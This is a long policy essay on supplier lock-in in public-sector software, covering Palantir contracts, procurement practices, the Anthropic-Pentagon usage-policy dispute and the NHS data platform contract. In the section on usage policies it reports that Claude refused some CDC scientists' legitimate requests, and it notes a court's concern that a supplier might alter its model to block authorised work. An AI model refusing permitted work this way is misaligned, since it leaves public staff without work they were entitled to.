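Let S be the total switching cost and T the number of years the customer will still need a system. If we ignore discounting, treating a pound next year as worth a pound today, the incumbent can charge up to S/T a year more than an equally good rival before the customer would save money by switching.

Suppose a health authority needs a system for four more years and would have to spend £40m to switch suppliers. The incumbent can charge up to £10m a year more than a rival before switching would save the authority money. A rival that is £8m a year cheaper would lose, because the £32m saved over four years is less than the cost of switching. If switching cost £20m, the incumbent could charge only £5m a year more. The same rival would then win, and the authority would be £12m better off over the four years.

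The result also depends on how far ahead the customer looks. If S is £20m, an authority that renews one year at a time compares that with one year's saving of £8m and stays with its supplier. If it does this four times, it misses the £12m net saving it would have made by switching at the start.

The same margin protects the incumbent's design choices. Suppose S is again £40m and the rival charges the same price as the incumbent. The incumbent's discharge list leaves out patients with no planned date, and staff spend £6m worth of time a year finding them by hand. The authority would still stay, because the £24m of time wasted over four years is less than £40m. The incumbent could even raise its price by almost £4m a year without losing the contract.

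This calculation includes only the costs that the customer counts. The authority pays for its staff's time, but a patient who spends an extra week in hospital suffers part of the harm from a bad list, and a claimant wrongly suspected by a fraud unit suffers nearly all of it. A design that mostly harms people outside the organisation could survive even if switching were cheap.

Some customers stay with a supplier because it has the best product, not because they are locked in. Mosley argued to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that any government dependence on Palantir would come from the software's usefulness and would not be technical. One test is whether the customer would choose the same product if it were starting from nothing.

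### What can leave and what has to be rebuilt

Mosley told the same hearing that the technical risk of the NHS becoming locked in was "extremely low". He said Foundry stores data in open formats and customers write their code in common languages such as Python, so they can move both to another platform. When the committee's chair asked exactly what a customer could take, Mosley replied that it owned the data and the logic, but would need "some substitute for the connections" to its other systems.

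The table applies this to the benefits fraud unit from the earlier example.

| Part of the system | What the unit could take | What it would have to do again |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Claimants, addresses and payments | Check that the move did not lose or alter anything |
| Code | The program that cleans and matches addresses | Adapt it to the new platform |
| Links | A list of which claimants share an address | Make one claimant's file lead to the others |
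| Actions | A description of what the "suspend payment" button does | Build the button and test it |
| Permissions | A list of who may see what | Recreate each restriction in the new product |
| Connections | Very little | Connect the claims database and the council's records |
| Staff habits | Investigators' knowledge of fraud | Teach them new screens and shortcuts |

Permissions may be harder to recreate than they look. Bartlett, who ran the NHS engineering team, told Computer Weekly that other suppliers "cannot replicate the Palantir ontology", partly because Foundry applies an object's security rules to anything derived from it. If the fraud unit hid claimants' names from junior staff, a new table made from those records would hide the names too. On a platform without this feature, engineers would have to restrict each new table separately, and could easily miss one.

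Bartlett meant this as praise, but it also suggests a high switching cost. A customer can copy an ordinary feature into another product, but it has to redesign whatever depended on an unusual one. Computer Weekly called the ontology Palantir's "most powerful lock-in mechanism" for much the same reason. In its own assessment, the Metropolitan Police warned of a "risk of lock-in" from its conduct pilot, which it had expected to last only a few months.

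Hennessy, from NHS Greater Manchester, told the Health and Social Care Committee that the Federated Data Platform is like a bank vault. Each organisation has its own safety deposit box and uses the bank's tools to build things in it. If it changes banks, it keeps the contents but leaves behind some of the tools, which it may never have fully understood. He agreed with the committee's chair that organisations that had very little before the platform are most at risk of lock-in. A region that assembled its own system from several products can replace one of them and keep the rest.

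The defence ministry was much more pessimistic about switching suppliers than Mosley had been when he spoke to MPs five months earlier. The Ministry of Defence's *Transparency Notice* (2025) explained why it intended to give Palantir a three-year contract worth £240.6m without a competition. The ministry argued that changing supplier would mean rebuilding the underlying data architecture, getting security approval again and retraining staff, and would disrupt military operations and planning. It said a change would also make it harder to work with NATO and other allies that use Palantir. The ministry signed the contract 13 days later, according to its award notice.

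Mosley's statement and the ministry's are compatible if he meant that the data and code can be moved elsewhere, while the ministry was counting all the work that would follow. Procurement law allows a direct award when changing supplier would cause disproportionate technical difficulties, so the ministry also had a reason to stress those difficulties. Palantir had a reason to play them down in front of MPs.

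The ministry's notice doesn't include the cost of switching suppliers. The contract costs about £80m a year, so a rival at half the price would save roughly £120m over the three years. Staying would then make financial sense only if switching cost more than that.

### New York: the data without the analysis

The New York Police Department (NYPD) had used Palantir's software since at least 2012 and was paying $3.5m a year as of 2015, according to BuzzFeed News' *There's A Fight Brewing Between The NYPD And Silicon Valley's Palantir*. In the summer of 2016, the NYPD began work on a replacement called Cobalt, which combined IBM products with software the police wrote themselves. The department wanted more control and expected Cobalt to be cheaper, and it planned to switch by the beginning of July 2017.

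The police could get their raw data back, but they also wanted the analysis their staff had produced with the software, such as the connections between people, cars and crimes. In February 2017 they asked Palantir for a copy, along with a key for translating it into Cobalt's format. Palantir delivered a file in May but refused to supply the key, arguing that this would expose its intellectual property. The police then asked Palantir to do the translation itself. In June it sent a file they could read, but the police found that it contained only the records they had originally put in.

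Palantir replied that customers' data and analysis were always available to them in an "open and nonproprietary format". The NYPD declined to comment, and BuzzFeed's account relies on unnamed people who knew about the dispute. It is unclear how the dispute ended.

Detectives could still have looked at their old analysis in Palantir's software, because customers kept a permanent licence, but they would have had no upgrades, and no support if it failed. They would also have had to check two systems for one case. The dispute is more than nine years old and Palantir may export more now, but it is still a good reason for a customer to ask for a sample export of its analysis, not just its data, long before it wants to leave.

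### The border system: two accounts of one exit

Mosley's own example of an easy exit was a Cabinet Office system that tracked goods crossing the UK border after Brexit. The government had worried that new checks would block the Channel ports. Palantir supported the system from around 2020 until the contract expired in 2024. Mosley told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the problem had become less important by then and that officials exported their data and logic to another system. "As far as I know, that went seamlessly," he said.

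Wrigley, an MP who had spent 40 years designing such systems, had heard otherwise. When he questioned Mosley, he said he had been told that the border system ended up not being used and that Palantir had resisted shutting it down. Mosley answered other parts of the long question but not this one. Neither man gave a cost, a timetable or the name of the replacement.

Even if Mosley is right, the example is weak evidence about a hospital. The government was winding down a system it needed less than before, so a few weeks of disruption would have mattered much less than on a ward. If Wrigley is right, there was hardly any work to move.

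### Homes for Ukraine: a full replacement

The best-documented exit is from the system behind Homes for Ukraine, the scheme through which people in the UK offer rooms to Ukrainian refugees. The housing department had to share data with the Home Office and councils almost immediately after the scheme began in March 2022. Palantir helped it set up a system in nine days and waived its fee for the first six months, an estimated £3.25m, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Homes for Ukraine scheme* (2023).

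The free agreement didn't oblige the department to stay, but by September 2022 the department had trained councils to use the system and had no secure replacement. Officials concluded that removing it would be disruptive and create safeguarding risks, because councils used it to record checks on hosts. The department signed a 12-month contract for £4.5m without a competition, but accepted that it should plan to leave because other products would probably cost less.

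In early 2023 the department again considered leaving. It could build its own system and commit to maintaining it, or pay to move the data to a commercial product of unknown quality. Either replacement might be late, which could put children who had come without their parents at risk. The department stayed for another year at £5.5m, 22% more than the year before, though some of the increase may have paid for extra work.

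Each of these decisions covered only the next 12 months, which made switching look especially expensive. Then, in February 2024, the government announced that Ukrainians could apply to stay for another 18 months, so the department could expect to need a system for longer. The contract also had a final date, and the UK government's *Homes for Ukraine* response to MPs explained that the service could not run beyond September 2025.

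The department, by then renamed the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG), started building its own system in the summer of 2024. MHCLG Digital's *From emergency to sustainability* (2026) describes how the team moved three years of data in phases, checking it at each stage, and opened the new system on time in September 2025. It launched with only the features that councils needed on the first day. The team ran drop-in sessions over the summer, wrote guides, made videos and provided phone support. The blog post does not name the old supplier, but MHCLG asked users about the move from Foundry in its *Homes for Ukraine new platform survey*.

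MHCLG says the new system saves "millions of pounds a year" in running costs, but it has not published the cost of building it. If the old contract still cost about £5.5m a year, the saving is presumably between £2m and £5.5m a year. A system that cost £8m to build (an invented figure) would then pay for itself in about one and a half to four years.

Users told MHCLG Digital that the new system was easier to navigate and that "safeguarding checks are easier to complete". The department chose these comments for its own blog, so they are not a fair sample. If they are typical, council staff spent three years using a more awkward system after officials first accepted that they should plan to leave it.

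The old design improved in that time. At first it confused councils and showed duplicate applications, but the National Audit Office found that the department had resolved many of these problems after councils complained. A customer that can't easily leave may still get improvements, especially when its own staff notice the fault.

This exit shows that a public body can replace Foundry in a live service that handles sensitive data, but it is a poor guide to what the same move would cost the NHS, whose platform connects many more kinds of data and supports far more of its users' daily work. Time could be as much of an obstacle as money. Bhayat told the Health and Social Care Committee that it took over 15 months to get from a full business case for the FDP through the original procurement, before anyone had moved any data.

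### Are AI coding tools making it cheaper to leave?

AI agents can now write, test and deploy an application with little human help, which should reduce the part of S spent on programmers. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) describes small teams using agents to produce working applications in days or weeks. Investors took the possibility seriously enough that an index of American software companies fell by about 25% in the first quarter of 2026.

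Suppose the health authority's £40m switching cost consists of £15m for rewriting applications and code, £10m for connecting and testing old hospital systems, £5m for security approval, and £10m for retraining staff and running both systems during the move. The rival that is £8m a year cheaper wins once the switching cost falls below £32m. If AI reduced only the £15m rewriting cost, it would have to cut it by a little more than half. That seems quite plausible for code that the authority can export and whose purpose it understands. It is less plausible for a workaround that an engineer never wrote down, because nobody could tell the AI what to reproduce or whether to do so.

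Klotz is more cautious about whether organisations should replace bought software with their own. A common estimate is that 60% to 80% of a program's lifetime cost comes after its initial development, from running, maintaining and improving it. An agency that builds its own system takes on those costs, although AI may reduce some of them too. He concludes that building is most attractive for simple utilities and for software tailored to what makes an organisation distinctive, while organisations will mostly keep buying regulated and critical systems. Most hospital and police systems are in that last group.

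He also points out that an organisation that builds with AI owns its code but comes to depend on the AI's supplier. The health authority might escape one supplier and then be unable to maintain its new system without another. This risk would be smaller if several companies' agents could work on the same code.

His paper is a theoretical analysis and does not measure any migrations. There seems to be no published case yet of a public body using AI to leave a large data platform and recording what it saved. MHCLG Digital does not mention AI in its account of the Homes for Ukraine move.

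Suppliers have the same tools, and an incumbent that spends less on programming can cut its price. If the health authority's supplier cut its price by £3m a year, the rival's advantage would shrink from £8m to £5m. The switching cost, S, would then have to fall to £20m, not £32m, before leaving paid off. Klotz adds that suppliers are using AI to fit their products more closely to each customer's work, which raises switching costs. A hospital that builds a dozen AI agents on Foundry's ontology would have to rebuild and test them all if it left.

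## Procurement: what price, scope and secrecy settle before the system runs

A public body has the most bargaining power before it depends on a supplier. Before its staff start using the software, it has usually agreed on the price, what staff may do with the software and how much the supplier can keep secret. These terms can affect later decisions as much as a default does, though the people who negotiate them may see them as matters of money and legal wording.

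### The £1 trial

Palantir's work for the NHS grew out of a meeting at 10 Downing Street in February 2020. Palantir's Louis Mosley told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the government had invited nearly every technology company with a presence in the UK and read out a list of what it needed to fight the pandemic. Palantir offered to combine the health service's data for free, in effect as a three-month trial, and charged £1 only because the contract had to go through a payment system. In December 2020 the NHS signed a two-year contract with Palantir for about £23m, and in 2023 a consortium led by the company won the Federated Data Platform (FDP) contract, worth up to £330m.

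Buyers have good reason to try software before paying for it. A hospital can't tell from a sales presentation whether a product will handle its records, and a failed trial costs much less than a failed seven-year contract. In early 2020 there was also no time for a long competition. Mosley compared the arrangement to a newspaper subscription, where the first few issues are free and readers who like them go on to pay full price.

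The newspaper comparison leaves out the work of switching systems. Someone who cancels a newspaper has nothing to rebuild, but the housing department had already trained councils to use Palantir's Homes for Ukraine system by the time the six free months ended and it had to pay. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, raised a different objection, that smaller companies can't afford to work for free.

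Suppose a health authority wants scheduling software for five years. A large supplier offers a free trial, but a smaller one can't afford the £100,000 it would need to run its own. The authority could pay each of them £100,000 to run a trial. If the smaller firm's product were better, the authority would save £200,000 a year, or £1m over the five years. Spending £200,000 on the two trials is therefore worthwhile if the smaller firm's product has more than a one-in-five chance of being better.

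If there had been a fair contest in 2020 instead of the £1 trial, Palantir might still have won it. It did win one in 2023, though by then it had worked with NHS data for more than three years, which most of its rivals had not.

### AI for a dollar

American AI companies made similar offers to the federal government in August and September 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic each charged $1 for their assistants, Google charged 47 cents per agency and xAI charged 42 cents. The General Services Administration negotiated the deals, most of which were to last about a year.

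At these prices an agency can let thousands of staff test whether an assistant helps them, and taxpayers lose almost nothing if it doesn't. But the agency learns little about what the assistant will cost later. If 10,000 employees come to rely on one and the supplier then charges $20 a month for each, the agency will have to pay $2.4m a year. It could have asked for a renewal price before the trial began, when four companies were competing for its attention.

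At prices as low as 42 cents, an agency also can't choose between the products on cost, and a start-up with a better product for reading benefit claims can't undercut them. The agency may take whichever product is easiest to install, and so accept its model's political leanings or refusals without comparing them with those of other models.

### Awards without a competition

Sometimes an agency doesn't invite rivals to bid. On 4 August 2026 the US deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, signed a one-page memo titled "Funding Palantir". He told two senior officials to fund up to $243.9m of Palantir's services through March 2027, and to work with the armed forces to "identify funding options" until the end of 2028, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*.

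The parts of Feinberg's memo that DefenseScoop quotes are about finding money, although Defense One's *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* summarises the memo as an order to find uses for the software. Feinberg said the purpose was to help the Pentagon understand delays in making and maintaining munitions, but he didn't identify the products or the contracts. Federal rules allow an award without competition for reasons such as urgency or national security, and Feinberg gave none of them. The memo isn't a contract, so officials may still have written the justifications afterwards.

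A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the department routinely issues such memos for many companies, but declined to name another or explain what the money would buy. Two sources linked the memo to a new programme that places business executives inside the military's procurement system. Executives in those posts might influence which suppliers an agency considers, just as vendors' engineers can influence which problem it tackles first.

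A familiar reason for skipping a competition is that only one company can do the work. In July 2025 the U.S. Army merged 75 contracts into a single agreement with Palantir, worth up to $10bn over ten years (U.S. Army, 2025). The contract-data site HigherGov lists an order under that agreement for Palantir licences, which the government did not open to competition because it believed only one company could supply them. That is bound to be true of Palantir licences, so rivals could have competed only if the Army had described the job it wanted done and left the choice of product open.

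Palantir has received $3.2bn in federal contract obligations since 2024, about half of it through contracts awarded without competition, according to data cited by Defense One. Across the government, such contracts made up 14.8% of awards in the first half of 2026, up from 12.6% a year earlier. The Palantir and government-wide shares may not be comparable, since the first measures money and the second may count contracts. In fiscal 2025, Palantir also won 40% of the Pentagon's unclassified spending through one simplified buying route meant to help newcomers, although that came to only $27m, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026).

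### Usage policies and "any lawful use"

A *usage policy* is a supplier's set of rules on what customers may do with its product. The customer promises in the contract to follow these rules, but the supplier may have no way of knowing whether it does. By contrast, a refusal that the supplier has trained into a model stops an official when they make the request.

The best-known conflict over such a policy is between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out most of the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's policy for military users was looser than its commercial one and let them use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It still banned, among other things, mass surveillance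 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude and had no technical means to enforce the policy. While these restrictions were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200m.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

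Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5pm on the 27th to accept. If Amodei did not, Hegseth would either declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

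Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers on 3 March. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, had written the memo justifying the designation. On the morning of 4 March he wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest contract wording.

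### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, as the law firm Jones Walker explains. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary.

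By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings users cannot inspect. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic. Under Lin's ruling, the Pentagon can still end its contracts with the company by lawful means.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. considered the other law and reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work. In April the same court had weighed the financial harm to one company against interference with the military "during an active military conflict" (quoted in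 Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

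The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, according to a Korean report of a BBC story (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). It missed its end-of-August target because several of its systems, including the Maven Smart System, which Palantir runs, relied on the model.

### The terms other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. By its account, it accepted use for "all lawful purposes", and the contract relied largely on existing law and Pentagon policy to limit surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI also kept control of the safety software around its models. It later said it had added an explicit ban on deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety software as "safety theater".

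정 reports that the Pentagon has also expanded its work with Google and xAI. Both companies presumably accepted some version of the "any lawful use" term, since Hegseth had ordered his department to include it in every AI contract.

The difference between a fixed prohibition and a reference to the law might not matter when the parties sign, but it would matter if Congress or the Pentagon later changed the rules to permit new uses. A supplier that had agreed to "any lawful use" would have agreed to those uses too, unless it had negotiated a separate limit.

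### Who should set the limits

The main argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can replace a president but not the chief executive of a software company. If one supplier may rule out autonomous weapons, another could refuse to let its product help a particular ally, and the armed forces would have to plan around the opinions of both. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, objects to a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses" of a product the military depends on.

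Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the prohibitions. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander with minutes to respond to an attack could reasonably see it as giving the company a veto.

A supplier's restrictions can get in the way of legitimate public work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its scientists' requests because of limits Anthropic had set for the general public. A rival model might have answered them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that Anthropic had caused the problem maliciously or carelessly, and the company worked with the government to fix it.

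Suppliers can reply that declining to sell something is not governing. Anthropic did not try to stop the Pentagon from building autonomous weapons with another company's model, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers to choose from.

Anthropic also had two kinds of reason for its prohibitions. One was that Claude was not reliable enough to decide whom to kill. The other was that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A more capable model could remove the first objection but would strengthen the second. Suppose an agency lawfully buys records on a million people. If each file takes ten minutes to read, reading them all would keep more than 90 analysts busy for a year, so in practice nobody would do it. An AI model could read them all without anyone breaking the law, because the law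 had relied on the work being impractical.

The Pentagon said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, or for weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was true, the two prohibitions would have hardly restricted it in practice, and the dispute was mostly about who had the right to set them.

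The Pentagon may insist on its terms and Anthropic may refuse them, in which case the Pentagon can buy from someone else. Neither side's principle requires more than that. The designation went much further and needed a separate justification. In an early analysis, the legal publication Lawfare accepted that Claude raised some real concerns about the supplier's reliability, but found that the government had exceeded its legal authority.

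Usage policies at least bring a supplier's values into public decisions openly, since the customer can read the rules before it signs. They matter more to a customer that can't switch suppliers. The Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude, even though it had several rival models available and a presidential order to hurry. A small city with one supplier might have to accept whatever rules that supplier set.

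### Redactions and trade secrets

The public often can't read the contract terms. NHS England published the FDP contract in December 2023 with 417 of its 586 pages completely blacked out, according to the Good Law Project, a campaign group that challenged the redactions. NHS England has since released more of the contract, but in 2023 patients had to rely on official summaries to learn what it said about their data.

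Governments can reasonably redact detailed prices, which a rival could use in the next tender, and descriptions of a system's defences, which could help an attacker. The case for redacting the reasons for an award is weaker. In 2024 the US Army bought Palantir licences and support for $45.2m without a full competition and published only a redacted justification, according to SAM Daily (2024), which reposts official notices. If the redactions hid which feature a rival supposedly lacked, that rival could neither dispute the claim nor build the feature before the next purchase.

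Trade-secret claims can keep the same information from the people whom a decision affects. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a six-year prison sentence imposed by a judge who had seen a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The supplier treated its formula as a trade secret, so neither Eric Loomis nor the judge could find out how the program had weighed the facts about him. The court thought the judge would have passed the same sentence without the score. It required a written warning about the secrecy in future cases, but the warning does not help a judge identify which part of the score to doubt.

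The buyer often doesn't know either. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent public-records requests to 42 American agencies about the algorithms they used. The agencies consistently lacked basic information, such as which data a supplier had trained its system on or which facts about a person went into a decision. An agency without this information can't give it to a journalist or a judge, even if it wants to.

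Suppliers have understandable reasons for disclosing little. Kuehnert and colleagues found that suppliers worried about legal risk, competitors and how readers would interpret their disclosures, and that they gained little by answering in detail. A buyer can give them more reason to answer by making the contract depend on it. The guidance on model bias now gives federal agencies some support for doing this, though it covers only language models.

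### Purchases that escape review

All these negotiations depend on somebody in the public body knowing that it is buying AI. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), by Nari Johnson and colleagues, draws on interviews with 19 employees who oversee such purchases in seven American cities. A formal tender gives a city its best opportunity to question a supplier, but cities also acquire AI without one. Departments can buy cheap products or accept free ones, and suppliers add AI features to software the city already has.

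Suppose a city requires a tender and an AI review for any purchase over $50,000. It spends three months examining a $60,000 chatbot that tells people when the library is open. The supplier of its planning software then adds a button that summarises residents' objections to new buildings, which skips the review because it is free. Of 400 people who object to one tower, 380 dislike its height and 20 point out that it would block the only step-free route to a clinic. The summary mentions only the height. Councillors who read nothing else approve a slightly shorter tower that still blocks the route.

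The city reviewed the chatbot because of its price, which measures how much public money is at risk but not how much the software could affect a decision. The free AI button also came with whatever secrecy and usage terms the city had accepted years earlier, before the product contained AI.

Nineteen interviews can't show how much AI goes unreviewed in this way, and cities willing to discuss the subject may well be more careful than most. A review doesn't guarantee effective oversight either, because Johnson and colleagues found that officials struggled to interpret suppliers' answers. A city could require staff to report any new AI feature that affects residents, whatever its price. But staff would report the planning button only if someone noticed that the last software update had added it.

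## The NHS Federated Data Platform: a contract written to prevent lock-in

NHS England spent most of 2023 running a competition for the Federated Data Platform (FDP), and wrote the contract partly so that it could leave Palantir later. The FDP is therefore a favourable case for testing whether contract terms can prevent lock-in. In November 2026 ministers had to decide for the first time whether to keep the supplier.

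The government told UK Parliament in a written answer that the contract follows the Government Legal Department's Model Services Contract, a standard set of terms. NHS England (2024) valued the contract at £182.2m in the award notice and forecast that the cost could reach £330m, but committed to neither figure. The NHS pays according to use, so its bill should fall if hospitals stop using the platform.

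### The protections and what they rely on

Most of the protections in the table come from NHS England's *Contract explainer*. The last column shows what the NHS would need for each protection to work.

| Protection | How it should work | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Short commitment | The NHS commits to three years, with options to add two, one and one, up to March 2031 | A replacement that is ready when a term ends |
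| Ownership | The NHS keeps the canonical data model and other work it commissions | Work that is useful without Foundry |
| Export | The NHS can take its data out at any time | Another system to put the data in |
| Exit planning | Palantir must help to move data and services to a successor | An early start |
| Step-in rights | In an extreme event, the NHS takes control of the service and limits access to data | Staff who can run the service |
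| In-house skills | NHS staff build and maintain many of the national products | Keeping those staff |
| Solution Exchange | Other suppliers offer applications for the platform | Suppliers willing to build on a rival's product |

Under the main text of the contract, NHS England's *FDP Services Agreement* (2023), the agreement ends by default after the first three years unless the NHS gives at least 90 days' notice that it wants to extend. People often call this a "break clause", which wrongly implies that the NHS had to act in order to leave. Ayub Bhayat, the director in charge of the platform, seems to have made the same mistake when he told the Health and Social Care Committee in June 2026 that the NHS had to give notice by December if it was not extending.

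The NHS can also end the agreement at any time without giving a reason, although it may then owe Palantir money. Palantir can end the agreement only if the NHS leaves an undisputed bill unpaid above a threshold that NHS England has redacted. It can drop an individual service only if an event beyond anyone's control has disrupted that service for more than 90 days. It must also keep the service running during a dispute. These terms partly address the worry that a supplier could pressure a government by withholding its software.

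Palantir must also hand over NHS data on request, in any format the NHS reasonably specifies. A similar clause would have helped the New York police get their data back, though not necessarily their analysis.

The Solution Exchange could reduce the NHS's dependence on Palantir for applications while increasing its dependence on Foundry. If a small British company writes a good theatre-scheduling tool for the exchange, hospitals gain an alternative to Palantir's, but they also have one more product to replace or adapt if they leave the platform. Shadbolt told the committee he doubted a rival could yet use the exchange to challenge an existing product, such as the one for managing cancer patients.

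### What each side owns

In its summary, NHS England says it owns the intellectual property in material it commissions, while Palantir keeps Foundry. But under the agreement, Palantir also keeps "specially written software", and the NHS gets a permanent, free licence to use and change it. The NHS's licence for Foundry lasts only for the contract and a period of help afterwards.

The NHS could keep its definitions of a patient and a bed, and use the engineer's code for the hypothetical hospital's discharge list for ever. But if that code fetches each patient's record through Foundry, it won't work on another platform until someone rewrites it.

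If the NHS asks during an exit, Palantir must give a replacement supplier a free licence to its software, on terms at least as good as the NHS's own. The NHS's licence is temporary, so a successor could probably run Foundry during the move but not build a lasting service on it.

The terms on know-how are more balanced than Martin Wrigley suggested when he told the committee that it "belongs entirely to Palantir". The contract excludes know-how from what the NHS owns, but gives the NHS a permanent, free licence to use any that the commissioned work contains. The confidentiality terms also let each side apply what it has learned to its ordinary business, as long as it doesn't disclose confidential information or infringe the other's rights.

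A separate clause bars Palantir from basing a product on NHS data or on any insight derived from it. If an engineer finds in a hospital's records that most cancelled operations fall on a Monday, Palantir may not build that finding into software for a hospital in Ohio. The clause probably does allow Palantir to reuse what the engineer learns by watching staff, such as that theatre managers prefer to see gaps as coloured blocks. Much of what an engineer learns in a hospital comes from both the data and the staff, and the NHS would struggle to prove which had shaped a later product.

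### Penalties for a service that fails

Many of the agreement's other remedies deal with a service that is late or broken. If Palantir misses its performance targets, the NHS can deduct money from its payments. If the problems are serious enough, the NHS can make Palantir pay for an outside adviser to help fix them. These terms are sensible, but they don't help the NHS if it wants to leave a supplier whose software works.

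Other rights are useful only to a customer that could leave. Palantir may change its standard platform terms on three months' notice without the NHS's consent, as long as the change applies to all customers and doesn't shift risk onto the NHS. The NHS can object if it expects serious harm. If the two sides can't agree within a few weeks, the NHS may end the contract at once without paying to do so. Palantir would have little reason to believe a threat to leave unless the NHS had another platform ready.

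Palantir must give three months' notice of new software, but updates to its cloud service are exempt. The FDP is a cloud service, so Palantir could probably update what a theatre manager sees at the top of the screen without giving that notice.

The agreement also has terms that bear on a supplier's politics. Palantir must not embarrass the NHS or damage public trust in it through anything it does "in relation to this Agreement", which would be hard to apply to a manifesto about the military draft. The rule for subcontractors is stricter, since the NHS can have one removed for embarrassing conduct unrelated to its work. The NHS might therefore have been able to insist on removing a subcontractor that had published the 22 points, but to remove Palantir for publishing them, it would probably have to use its general right to end the contract without a reason.

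### What the platform has achieved

Whether the NHS should want to leave depends partly on how much the platform helps. Preet Kaur Gill, then the responsible minister, told the committee in June 2026 that 139 trusts were using it and that it had helped 100,000 patients have procedures. Bhayat added that 117 of the 134 acute trusts, which run general hospitals, were using it by the end of March, against a contractual target of 100. He also said 94,000 patients had benefited from its cancer tools, and that the NHS had used it to set up a meningitis B vaccination programme within weeks. Another minister had said the platform could eventually bring benefits of up to £2.4bn.

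The government's major-projects authority rated the programme green in July 2025, a rating only 14% of major projects achieved. The rating shows the programme was on track but doesn't show that it had made patients better off. The number of trusts using the platform is also only a rough guide to how much they like it, because NHS England had told them in its planning guidance that they "should" adopt it. Bhayat said this was never an order and that trusts with better tools could keep them.

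The main weakness in the evidence is the lack of a comparison group. Suppose hospitals that do 2 million operations a year join the platform and do 100,000 more the next year, a rise of 5%. If operations at other hospitals rose 4% over the same period, the hospitals that joined would probably have done about 80,000 of the extra operations anyway, leaving about 20,000 that could be due to the platform. Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust told the committee that nobody yet knew what would have happened without the platform.

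The gains also seem to be very uneven. Two MPs cited the same Financial Times article about Chelsea and Westminster, a London trust, but described it differently. Ben Coleman said the trust had received 84% of the platform's benefit, while Andrew George said its outpatient waiting list had fallen by 84%. If either is right, Chelsea and Westminster is a poor guide to what a typical trust can expect. Wrigley added that the trust had measured its progress from just after the pandemic, when its performance was unusually weak.

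*Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract* (Hegarty, 2026) reports that NHS England has admitted it cannot show "cause and effect". Tom Hegarty works for Foxglove, a group that campaigns against Palantir's role in the NHS. Foxglove's investigation found that a third of trusts using the tools were doing fewer operations than before. Like the official claims, that finding doesn't show cause and effect, since those trusts might have done even fewer operations without the platform. Strikes, closed wards or a shortage of anaesthetists could hide a real benefit.

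Only 17 acute trusts had not joined by the end of March, so a simple comparison of users with non-users would now reveal little. But trusts joined at different times, so an evaluator could compare those that joined early with those that had not yet joined. Imperial College London is leading the independent evaluation that NHS England commissioned, and the final report is due in 2029, according to Stan. Coleman suspected that whoever arranged this timetable had assumed the contract would continue. Bhayat denied it, and Scobie thought the evaluation had simply taken longer to commission than planned.

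### The first renewal

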